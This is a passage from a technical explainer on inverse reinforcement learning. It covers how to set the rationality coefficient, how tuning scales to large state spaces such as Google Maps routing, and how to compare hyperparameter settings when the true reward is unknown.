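A low β allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. In the earlier bridge example, the main road has a reward of −3, the side road −1, and crossing the bridge −3, with γ = 0.9. A driver with β = 1 who looks only at the first step takes the side road on 88% of days. Suppose the learner is given the rewards of both roads and also uses β = 1, but models the driver as planning ahead. It then infers a reward of 0 for the bridge, which would mean that the driver doesn't mind crossing it.

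No positive β gives the correct reward. With plenty of data, the inferred reward is 2.2 at β = 0.5 and −1.1 at β = 2, and it never falls below −2.2, however large β is. Lowering β makes the estimate worse here because the learner must then infer a larger difference in value to explain a consistent preference.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied such errors systematically by changing parts of the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state from the reward and the value of the next state. For example, they shortened the planning horizon to simulate a short-sighted person and inflated the probability of good outcomes to simulate an optimist. They also simulated people who overestimate their control over events or who dislike losses more than they like gains. They ran these simulated people in random MDPs with ten states and 64 possible rewards, and calculated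 the exact posterior over the rewards from their behaviour.

When the learner modelled a biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the demonstrations could make its posterior less accurate than its prior. For example, in one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes far-sighted planning concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

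Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, so some of the damage may come from overconfidence rather than the wrong kind of model. A low enough β keeps the posterior close to the prior and limits the harm. Ghosal and colleagues tested fitted values of β on similar biases and found that they helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to focus on the most intense moment of an experience. For demonstrators with both biases, the share of achievable reward lost was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting didn't help with optimism. The best β for an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on one task didn't carry over well.

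A rough model of a person's bias can work better than a precise β. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better results than the Boltzmann model. Assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming only random mistakes, both when the learner modelled a person who discounts the future steeply as one who plans a fixed number of steps ahead and when it did the reverse.

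When the learner knows a person's exact bias, the person's mistakes can help it infer the reward. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake, but only when the reward gave enough weight to speed, and this revealed about half of the missing information. The learner had the correct model of the driver in these simulations, which a user watching real people wouldn't have.

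### Starting with a default

The simplest procedure is to choose a value in advance. Ghosal and colleagues note that many papers set β to 1 by leaving it out of the formula, and that others choose a fixed value by rule of thumb. A default requires no extra data, but its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards are measured in minutes of waiting, β = 1 means that the driver picks the better of two options 73% of the time when they differ by one minute. If rewards are measured in hours, the options must differ by a whole hour for the driver to be that reliable.

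It helps to translate the default into behaviour like this before using it. The user can pick a difference in reward, d, that matters clearly but not overwhelmingly, estimate the share p of choices the person would get right, and calculate β = ln(p/(1 − p))/d. If the user is unsure about p, the evidence from Ghosal and colleagues supports using the lower end of the plausible range, provided the rewards have room to adjust.

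Paul Christiano and colleagues used a different safeguard in 2017, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as an alternative to the rationality coefficient. Their model assumes that people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and answer at random the other 10%, so with two options every answer has a probability of at least 5%. In the example with two rewards, choosing A at β = 5 raises the belief in the first reward to 94.4% instead of 99.3%, and no β can raise it above 95%. The error rate must also be chosen by hand, but it prevents one careless answer from dominating the result.

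### Calibrating on a known reward

Calibration replaces the guess with a measurement. The user gives the person a reward to pursue, records the choices, and finds the β that makes them most likely:

β̂ = argmax_β Σᵢ log P(choiceᵢ | known reward, β)

Suppose the driver plays a game in which route A always earns one more point than route B, and picks A in 15 of 20 rounds. The estimate is β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 per point. With only 20 rounds, a 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. If the driver picked A every time, the likelihood would keep rising with β, giving no finite estimate, so the game needs some choices that are hard enough to produce mistakes.

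In simulation, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β accurately from their 20 queries, with an average error of about 0.05 for each kind of feedback. They acknowledge that in practice someone has to get a person to adopt a known reward. Earlier work managed this in a driving simulator, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers it infeasible for most tasks. The survey also lists fatigue as a reason a person's β might change over time.

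The calibration gives β per point, so the user still has to decide how many points a typical difference between real routes is worth. Ghosal and colleagues gave all their reward vectors the same length, which in effect assumes that people care equally strongly about every task. A driver who doesn't much mind which route they take would look exactly like a careless driver with strong preferences.

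### Estimating β together with the reward

If calibration isn't possible, the user can try to infer β and the reward from the same data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, citing 2020 work by Viktor Bengs and Eyke Hüllermeier. This is because a change in the size of the reward can offset a change in β, so joint estimation needs a restriction on the reward that prevents this.

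Fixing the length of the weight vector is one such restriction, but it may not be enough. In the earlier table, β = 1 and β = 2 both fit the commute perfectly with weight vectors of length 1. The gym trips add a separate measurement of distance. Together, the two sets of trips give βw_km = 0.549 and βw_wait = 1.242. Since the weight vector has length 1, β is the length of this pair, √(0.549² + 1.242²) = 1.36, and the weights are 0.40 and 0.91. This value of β still depends on the features' units and on the feature list being complete.

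Other methods use knowledge about the form of the preferences. Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimates a person's utility function and the scale of their errors together from choices between pairs of options. The method also uses prior information about the person's risk preferences. If that information is wrong, the noise estimate may be wrong too.

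A Bayesian learner can put a prior on β and average over its possible values. This is better than treating β as known, but where the data determine only the product of β and the reward, the priors on β and the reward determine how that product is divided between them.

### Separate values for people and kinds of feedback

When several people share the same preferences, their choices reveal their relative reliability. Suppose two drivers choose between routes that differ only by two minutes of waiting. The first takes the better route 80% of the time and the second 94% (16 times in 17). The log-odds are 1.39 and 2.77, so the second driver's β is twice the first's. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) estimates such ratios and the value of each option together, without calibration data, and reports better results than methods that assume everyone is equally rational. The absolute level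 of β remains unknown, and the method can't distinguish a more reliable driver from one who minds waiting more.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives each demonstrator i a coefficient βᵢ and a personal error εᵢ in the reward weights, so the demonstrator acts on θ + εᵢ instead of the shared weights θ. The method estimates θ, the errors and the coefficients together. This can separate a clumsy demonstrator from one with a mistaken idea of the task. But if all the demonstrators make the same mistake, adding it to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves their behaviour unchanged, so the user has to assume that the errors are small or cancel out across people.

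Another option is to set each demonstrator's β from a declared skill level. Kim and colleagues describe a baseline that converts a declared bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality into a β before fitting the reward, so demonstrators with the same bound get the same β. This avoids the identification problem but depends on the accuracy of the declarations.

Each kind of feedback needs its own coefficient for similar reasons. If the questionnaire includes a choice with the same two-minute difference in waiting that the driver faces on the road, the user can estimate the ratio of the coefficients by comparing the two log-odds. Without an overlapping question, the user can't tell whether the driver answers more carefully or cares more about tolls.

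The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should request. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, even if it was equally low for both, and that demonstrations were more informative when β was high. A noisy demonstrator can choose among many actions that reveal little about the reward, while a comparison can offer just two options chosen to reveal as much as possible. A common approach is to start with demonstrations and then refine the reward with comparisons, which can waste effort when the person finds demonstrating hard.

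In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. Using the correct values mattered most when the robot chose what to ask, and a default of 1 underestimated the reliability of comparisons. In another simulation, the robot assumed β = 10 for all feedback when the true values were between 0.1 and 1. Using the correct values to interpret the answers then mattered more, because the robot was overconfident in all of them. So underestimating β is less safe when the robot also uses it to decide what to ask.

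### A value for each judgement

Even one person giving one kind of feedback may be more reliable on some questions than on others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β across individual judgements. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and the comparisons train a reward model. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The coefficient for that judgement is then

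β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a judgement with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05.

The tests used questions designed to trigger known biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated the preference labels, and in the main test three quarters of them favoured the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter language model, and counted how many of 2,900 held-out questions the language model answered correctly.

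| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model was right 42.4% of the time. Other fixed values of β, and random values for each judgement, did about as badly as β = 1 in the main test. For fixed values, this is expected from the rescaling argument. If three of four labels favour the biased answer, the best-fitting reward favours it too, and changing β changes only the size of its lead. Setting β separately for each label can reverse the order. With β = 0.05 for the three biased labels and 0.95 for the correct one, the best-fitting reward puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.5.

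The improvement depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. The 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy all improved by over 80 percentage points, while the four with accuracy below 55% improved by at most one point. The judge for this dataset was a small model, and for some biases it tended to pick the unbiased answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this with 20 labelled examples per bias. They also chose k and θ by how well the resulting reward model separated correct from biased answers on validation questions. The method therefore requires known correct answers for at least part of the data.

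The method is better read as a way of weighting labels by how reliable the judge considers them than as a model of how people choose. The judge evaluates the answer that the person picked, so β depends on the choice it is supposed to explain. With the values above and a reward difference of 2.5, the formula gives a 91% probability of choosing the correct answer and a 47% probability of choosing the biased one, which add up to more than 100%.

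This works well for questions with a correct answer, but many preferences don't have one. If a person prefers a blunt reply to a polite one, a judge that labels this a bias would replace the person's preference with its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that their method reinterprets people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found people less rational.

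## Why tuning gets harder as the state space grows

In their 2018 preprint, Arora and Doshi link the difficulty of tuning to the number of states but don't explain why the two are related. Four effects could produce the link. Testing each setting takes more computation in a larger state space, and the same demonstrations visit a smaller share of the states. Trips from start to goal may also get longer, which changes the behaviour that a given β describes. The inputs also affect one another, so the user can't safely tune them one at a time.

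### What a trial costs

To compare settings by trial and error, the user has to run the whole IRL loop for each one. Suppose there are four inputs with five candidate values each, which makes 5⁴ = 625 settings. For each setting, the learner updates the reward 200 times, and after every update it plans by sweeping through all the states 100 times. A sweep looks at 4 actions in each state and 3 possible next states for each action. With S states, the number of operations is

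625 × 200 × 100 × 4 × 3 × S = 150,000,000 × S

The table shows how long this takes at a billion operations per second.

| States | Time for all 625 settings |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 seconds |
| 1 million | 42 hours |
| 100 million | 174 days |

These figures are only illustrative, and approximate planners change them completely. For exact planning, they may be too low, because 100 sweeps aren't always enough. Information about the goal spreads one step per sweep, so maximum entropy IRL needs at least as many sweeps as there are steps between the goal and the farthest state. Opposite corners of a square grid with a million cells are about 2,000 steps apart. With 2,000 sweeps per update, the 42 hours become 35 days.

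Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, timed a single update of maximum entropy IRL on grids of different sizes. It took 1.8 seconds with 225 states, 24 seconds with 625, and 5.8 hours with 9,025. Forty times as many states took about 11,000 times as long, perhaps because the program didn't take advantage of each cell leading to only a few others. At 5.8 hours per update, trying the 625 settings would take 83 years.

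### What the demonstrations leave out

Six yes/no properties can describe 64 states, and 20 can describe about a million. A record of 1,000 steps could include every state in the small problem, but at most 0.1% of the states in the large one. Arora and Doshi note in the journal version of their survey that the expert must demonstrate more trajectories to maintain the same coverage as the problem grows.

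A setting is harder to judge when the demonstrations cover little of the state space. Suppose each road has its own reward, and a penalty pulls that reward towards a starting value. If neither the demonstrations nor the predicted routes use a road, its reward doesn't affect the fit and stays at the starting value the user chose. Held-out trips in the same area as the demonstrations can't be used to test whether that value was a good choice.

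Coverage depends on the amount of data as well as the number of states. The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues used about 1,850 training trips on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. If each trip crossed 100 segments, that makes 185,000 visits, so even if no two trips shared a road, at least 38% of the segments had no visits. Google's researchers had 110 million training trips and 200 million states. At about 100 segments per trip, each state had an average of 55 visits, which is much better coverage than in the smaller taxi study, though busy roads must account for most of those visits.

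Shared features also reduce how much of the state space the demonstrations must cover. The 22 feature weights in the taxi study apply to every street, including those no taxi used.

### Longer trips and the same β

Suppose an expert walks along a corridor towards a goal with a reward of 10. At each step it can move towards the goal or away from it, and moving away lengthens the trip by two steps. At a distance of n steps, the right move is better by

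10γⁿ − 10γⁿ⁺² = 10γⁿ(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9 and β = 3, the Boltzmann formula gives the expert a 97% chance of moving toward the goal from five steps away, but only a 51% chance from fifty. These settings therefore describe a competent expert in a short corridor, but in a long one they describe an expert who wanders almost at random until the goal is near. If the real expert walks straight to the goal from fifty steps away, the learner has to explain this some other way, such as by inferring a far larger reward at the goal.

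Maximum entropy IRL without discounting has a different problem with size. The learner has to add up the exponentiated rewards of all possible routes, including those that go round in circles. On a large grid with four moves from each cell and a cost of c per move, there are roughly 4ⁿ routes of n moves, and each has a weight of e^(−βcn). The total therefore behaves like

Σₙ (4e^(−βc))ⁿ

which is finite only if 4e^(−βc) is below 1. At β = 1 and a cost of 2 per cell, this number is 0.54. Now suppose the user halves the width of the cells to describe the world more finely. The grid has four times as many cells, and crossing one costs only 1, so the number rises to 1.47 and the total becomes infinite. Long routes are now so numerous that the predicted expert never arrives. To prevent this, β must be above 1.39, twice the minimum for the coarse grid.

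*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) proves a general condition for the total over all paths to be finite. The researchers saw the training loss jump when rewards came close to zero, and controlled it by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping conditions. Ziebart and colleagues had noted that the total can be infinite even when every state has a negative reward. If the demonstrations reach their goals, the best-fitting weights always give a finite total, but the search for them can still pass through weights that make it infinite.

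The choice of behaviour model also matters more when there are many routes. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann model that chooses at each junction, as in Bayesian IRL, gives one half to the route that starts separately and one quarter to each of the others. If 99 routes began on the same road, the separate route would have a probability of 1% in the maximum entropy model and still 50% in the Boltzmann model. No value of β removes this difference, because the routes are equally good.

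### Settings that only work together

A user who notices the problem in the long corridor might raise γ to 0.99 or β to 28. Suppose the real expert makes the right move 97% of the time, and the demonstrations contain as many moves from five steps away as from fifty. The table shows the average log-probability of a move under each pair of settings. Values closer to zero are better, and random guessing gives −0.69.

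| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| β = 28 | −0.76 | −0.15 |

Changing γ or β alone makes the fit worse, while changing both makes it nearly as good as possible. Raising only γ reduces the difference between the two moves near the goal, so the model predicts more mistakes there than the expert makes. Raising only β makes the model assign very low probability to the few mistakes the expert makes near the goal. A user who tested these changes one at a time would keep the original settings. Smaller changes could lead to the better pair but take more trials.

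Testing every combination of the four inputs takes 625 trials, while tuning one input at a time would take only 17. For 100 million states, that would cut the tuning time from 174 days to less than five. Adding a fifth input with five values would raise the number of combinations to 3,125.

β interacts with the prior too. In the three-state problem from *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, a very high temperature makes the model expert choose almost at random whatever the rewards are. Each update then pushes the rewards of visited and unvisited states further apart, and only the prior's variance limits the gap.

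The opposite problem appears in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), which deals with rewards that depend on past events as well as the current state. A high rationality coefficient makes the likelihoods of two rewards so different that the prior hardly matters. Longer records have the same effect. If each observed step is 10% more likely under one reward than under the other, 100 steps are about 14,000 times as likely under it.

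As a remedy, the paper raises the likelihood ratio to the power 1/T before multiplying it by the prior ratio. Suppose a proposed reward has a likelihood 22,000 times that of the current one, but a prior probability only a hundredth as large. An ordinary sampler always accepts it, while a sampler with T = 5 accepts it 7% of the time. This restores some of the prior's influence, but the user now also has to set T and a schedule for changing it during the run.

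### A road network in 2008

Ten years before Arora and Doshi's preprint appeared, the taxi study modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. Their claim that existing methods don't scale past a few dozen states is therefore wrong if taken literally. The taxi study has only about three actions per state, however, so it doesn't test their other limit, of ten actions.

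Ziebart and colleagues simplified the problem by treating the result of each turn as certain and by training the model on a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. Restricting the routes saved time and kept most loops out of the calculation, but someone had to decide which routes counted as reasonably good.

Google's researchers considered a related shortcut, re-ranking the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests, but rejected it because the driver's actual route is often not among them. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead presents an exact algorithm that reportedly learns better rewards than approximate ones and can handle a large set of driver data.

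### Google Maps

*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) aims to learn how travellers trade off factors such as arrival time, tolls, directness and road surface. The road network has 200 million states. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate rewards for individual edges of the network. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each.

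Their planning method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), limits the expensive part of the calculation to a chosen number of steps, H:

1. Find the best route to the destination from each road segment under the current reward, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast standard method.
2. Starting from the values of these routes, run H sweeps of the maximum entropy calculation.
3. Predict what a driver would do who chooses noisily for H steps and then follows the best route.
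4. Compare this prediction with the recorded trip and update the reward.

With no limit on H, the method is maximum entropy IRL. With H = 1 it uses the behaviour model of Bayesian IRL, and with H = 0 it becomes maximum margin planning. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that drivers may consider all routes over a short distance and only approximate the rest. H is therefore an assumption about how people plan as well as a limit on computing time.

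The researchers first compared methods in nine cities. The table shows how often the best route under each reward exactly matched the traveller's route. RHIP was the planner for the learned rewards.

| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, linear | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
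| Learned, separate reward for each edge | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned, neural network plus edge rewards | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Worldwide, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the full model, a relative gain of 15.9%. The paper also reports a relative gain of 24.1% for two-wheelers, for which no worldwide data were available. Most of the gain comes from the edge rewards. The choice of planner made much less difference, since maximum entropy IRL with the same full reward matched 50.1% of car trips in the nine cities.

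Some edge rewards correct map errors rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large bonus that cancelled the error. Such corrections are useful for navigation, but they provide little information about preferences. Edge rewards also can't be applied to roads that didn't exist during training.

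The system also needed many choices by hand:

| Input | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|
| Features | Predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and changes of road name, among others |
| Starting costs | For the linear and neural-network rewards, within 2% of the existing formula with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads |
| Limits on the reward | No positive rewards, and a penalty of 10⁻⁷ on the size of each edge reward |
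| Temperature setting | 10, 20 or 30 in the nine cities; worldwide, 30 for the linear part and 10 for the edge rewards |
| Planning horizon H | 2, 10 or 100 in the nine cities; 10 or 100 worldwide |
| Neural network | Two hidden layers of 18 units |
| Demonstrations | Trips from two weeks, without loops, poor GPS signals or unusually long routes |

For the data cleaning, they relied on people with at least five years' experience of curating route databases.

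To save computing time, the researchers reused most settings from the nine cities and varied only H and a learning rate in the worldwide model. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years, or one graphics processor running for 1.4 years. At that rate, trying 625 settings would take 875 GPU-years.

Reusing the settings seems to have worked fairly well. Accuracy was nearly the same in regions with few states and regions with many, which is evidence that more states don't always make tuning harder. One likely reason is that a larger map doesn't make people's trips longer. The average car trip was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 road segments, so planning didn't need a longer horizon in larger regions. But the researchers didn't test other temperatures worldwide, and a better value may exist.

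The best setting also depended on the measure. In the nine cities, the edge rewards alone matched more car trips than the linear reward, but their average negative log-likelihood was worse, at 26.7 compared with 3.9 for the linear reward (lower is better).

### Avoiding repeated planning

Li and Burdick avoid planning altogether by learning a different quantity. For each state, a neural network outputs

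f(s) = r(s) + γV\*(s)

where V\* is the value of acting optimally from that state. Given f and the transition probabilities, the learner can calculate the rest directly:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) f(s′)

r(s) = f(s) − γ max_a Q\*(s, a)

For example, suppose f is 6 in the current state and the two actions lead to states where f is 5 and 3. With γ = 0.9, the reward of the current state is 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, using the larger of the two next values. These formulas give a reward and optimal values that agree with each other for any function the network represents, so the learner can adjust the network to fit the expert's actions without solving the MDP after each update. The method of Bajgar and colleagues starts from Q\* for the same reason.

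On the grid with 9,025 states, Li and Burdick's method cut the time for one update from 5.8 hours to 3.3 seconds. At that speed, the 625 settings would take about five days instead of 83 years. They also applied the method to patients with spinal cord injuries, who shifted their weight in directions that a physician called out. A grid of 100 by 100 positions with eight directions of movement gave 80,000 states. They estimate that 100 updates took about a minute and that other methods would need two to four weeks. Their timings imply a similar duration for just 9,025 states, so the other methods would probably need much longer with 80,000.

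The user still supplies β, γ and a transition model, though the model only has to cover the states that the expert visited. With a network, the user must also choose when to stop training. On small test grids, the learned reward became more accurate and then less accurate during training, even though the fit to the demonstrations kept improving. Li and Burdick suggest stopping early, but the user can't see when accuracy peaks without knowing the true reward. In the clinical data, the learned rewards gave no clear overall result, since spinal cord stimulation seemed to help patients follow some instructions but not others.

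Another option is to plan over short distances only. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* matches the demonstrations piece by piece and joins the local solutions, so the learner doesn't have to plan over the whole state space. The method is meant for robots and other systems with many continuous variables, and it can use a simulator whose inner workings are unknown. The user still has to choose the length of each piece.

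### What a feature map makes possible

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study how much data a learner needs when the state space is large or even infinite. They assume a linear MDP, in which the same d features describe both the rewards and the transitions:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′)

The learner knows the feature map φ but not θ or μ, which may differ from one time step to the next. The expert is optimal. Every episode lasts H steps, where H is the length of the whole task, unlike in RHIP.

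Even with this much structure, a learner can't efficiently find all the rewards that make the expert optimal. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of expert observations needed grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask for its action in any state. Whether a reward makes the expert optimal depends on the expert's exact choices, so the learner may be unable to tell if it hasn't seen the expert's action in even one state.

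The problem becomes easier if the learner only has to measure how much the expert loses under each reward, as in the team's later work on reward compatibility. One of their examples is an expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and vegetable soup at −1, and therefore always eats the muffin. Under a reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake, the expert is not optimal but loses only 0.01. Under a reward of 1 for soup and −1 for the other two, the expert loses 2. Small errors in the data change these losses only slightly, but they can completely change which rewards pass the exact test, which requires the expert to be optimal.

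Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment to estimate the best achievable result and uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's result. In a linear MDP, an accuracy of ε with probability 1 − δ requires at most about

H³d / ε² × log(1/δ) demonstrations

H⁵d / ε² × (d + log(1/δ)) episodes of exploration

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The number of states appears in neither formula. Long tasks are still expensive, because doubling H multiplies the limit on demonstrations by 8 and the limit on exploration by 32. If every combination of state and action needs its own feature, d grows with the state space and the advantage disappears.

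Lazzati and colleagues say linear MDPs are too restrictive for many real applications, and don't test the algorithm in experiments. The user also has to choose the largest loss at which a reward still counts as compatible, and this choice matters particularly when the expert makes mistakes.

Above all, the user must provide the features φ, which now have to describe how the world changes as well as what the expert wants. Lazzati and colleagues show that if no weighted sum of the features can separate the expert's actions from the alternatives at any step, the only reward under which the expert is optimal is zero everywhere.

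## Comparing settings when the true reward is unknown

The usual way to tune a learning algorithm is to train it with many settings and keep the one with the highest score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score is the reward that the agent collects. IRL users don't have this score because they are still trying to find the reward. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers commonly tune with the true reward anyway, because their simulators come with one. A user who had such a reward could train an agent on it directly, without demonstrations.

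*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) continues this practice. It used an automatic search to choose each algorithm's settings, with 200 expert demonstrations. Each training run was evaluated ten times, and the search used the best average reward as the run's score. This is a fair way to measure an algorithm's best performance, but it gives a user without a reward little idea of what to expect.

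### Held-out demonstrations

The user can set aside some demonstrations, fit a reward to the rest under each setting, and calculate the average log-probability of the held-out actions. This can reveal overfitting, and can reveal a missing feature if the demonstrations are varied enough. For example, on an equal mix of the driver's commutes and gym trips, a reward based on distance alone scores −0.64, hardly better than the −0.69 of a coin toss, while one based on distance and waiting scores −0.41.

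A held-out score can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour. Shaping and uncertain outcomes both produce such rewards. For example, suppose the driver can take a road with a reward of −2.5 or a ferry that is late on 20% of days. The table compares two possible rewards for the ferry at β = 1.

| Ferry on time | Ferry late | Average today | Takes the ferry today | Takes the ferry if half are late |
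|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −2 | 62% | 27% |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | 62% | 62% |

The driver has to choose before knowing whether the ferry will be late, so only the average over late and on-time crossings affects the choice. Each held-out trip has the same probability under both rewards, so no number of trips can distinguish them. But if the ferry becomes less reliable, the first reward predicts that most drivers like this one will switch to the road, while the second predicts no change.

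### Comparing what the policy does

The user can also run the learned policy and compare its feature expectation with the expert's, which catches mistakes that build up over time. For example, two policies may each match 99% of the expert's actions, but when they err, one brakes a little early, while the other leaves the road and ends up in situations that no demonstration covers. Both may get the same score on single actions, but their feature expectations will be very different.

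Policies with equal feature averages can still behave differently, as with the weaving car, and matching averages doesn't protect against a missing feature. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't reproduce the expert's policy exactly, and aims for a policy that does well under every reward in a given class. This still assumes that the class contains the true reward.

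### Changing the environment

To tell the two ferry rewards apart, the user could fit the reward to trips from before the ferry became unreliable and use it to predict later trips. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that if two rewards rank all policies the same way, they still do so when only the starting point changes. So trips from a new neighbourhood can reveal overfitting, but they can't separate the ferry rewards. A change in the transitions or the discount factor can, though none of the common behaviour models guarantees that a learned reward will still rank policies correctly after such a change.

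Such a test covers only the change that took place. If a ferry becomes less reliable, the driver's response shows how much they mind being late, but not how much they mind paying a toll. Researchers can easily alter a simulated robot's physics, but someone studying commuters may have to wait for roadworks.

### Asking a person

An expert who watches the learned policy can notice problems that no listed feature measures, such as a robot arm swinging a full cup over someone's head. But the expert sees only behaviour, and a wrong reward can produce good behaviour in the environment where it was fitted.

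Watching policies also takes time. Hussenot and colleagues averaged most of their scores over 50 episodes per policy. Comparing 25 settings this thoroughly would mean watching 1,250 episodes. Hussenot and colleagues also warn that biased judgements can lead the user to select biased policies.

### Choosing settings without the reward

Hussenot and colleagues tested several substitutes for the true reward on nine simulated tasks, five with walking robots and four with a robot hand. They used three imitation methods: behavioural cloning, which copies actions without learning a reward; an adversarial method similar to GAIL; and PWIL, which rewards an agent for staying close to the expert's states and actions. For each method and task, they trained 500 agents, with 100 random settings for each of five random seeds. They then simulated 100 users who each picked the best of 25 settings according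 to one substitute, and checked the picks against the true reward.

| Substitute | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State divergence | How far the agent's visited states are from the expert's | Best for all three methods |
| Action error | How far the agent's actions are from the expert's in the expert's states | Worse, but at least 75% of the expert's score in some cases |
| Random network distillation | How unusual the agent's states are compared with the expert's | Good for walking robots, less so for the robot hand |
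| Learned reward | The agent's total under its own learned reward | Usually worse than action error |

State divergence is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the agent's states would have to move to match the expert's. When the simulated users chose both the method and its settings this way, their agents scored about as well as the demonstrator on average. For each method taken separately, however, choosing settings by a substitute led to much lower scores on the robot-hand tasks than choosing them by the true reward, so published scores tuned on the true reward can be much too optimistic. It made little difference whether the users compared the agent with the training demonstrations or with held-out ones.

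Judging by the last row of the table, a learned reward is unlikely to help select its own settings. The adversarial method's reward changes throughout training, and the scale of a learned reward often depends on the settings, so the total learned rewards from two runs may not be comparable.

Another option is to tune on a similar task that has a known reward. The table shows how well this worked for the adversarial method on four walking robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

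| Settings chosen on | Score on Ant | Score on Hopper | Score on Walker2d | Score on Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Hopper | 0.12 | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.31 |
| Humanoid | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

The best settings for Hopper were nearly useless on Ant and Humanoid. Choosing settings using several tasks helped, but even settings chosen using all the other tasks in the group did worse than those chosen by state divergence on the task itself.

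These results have two limits for IRL. The demonstrations came from trained agents, and Hussenot and colleagues leave flawed demonstrations as an open problem. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the setting with the lowest state divergence may be the one that best reproduces them. The study also scored policies in the environment where they were trained. Behavioural cloning can score best on that test without learning a reward, so the results don't show which settings give a reward that works in other environments.

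*Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) found a strong correlation between a reward based on Wasserstein distance and the true reward in every environment. On Walker2d, the two measures still disagreed about which method was best, because the one with the higher true reward was further from the expert. State divergence is therefore good at rejecting poor settings but less reliable for choosing between good ones.

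### Which settings matter in adversarial imitation

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, used one configurable program to train over 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrations. They first varied 57 settings at random, then removed the clearly poor options and varied the remaining 43 settings in a second round of more than 250,000 agents. They scored every agent by the true reward, so a user can't repeat the procedure on a task where that reward is unknown, but can still learn from the study which settings deserve attention.

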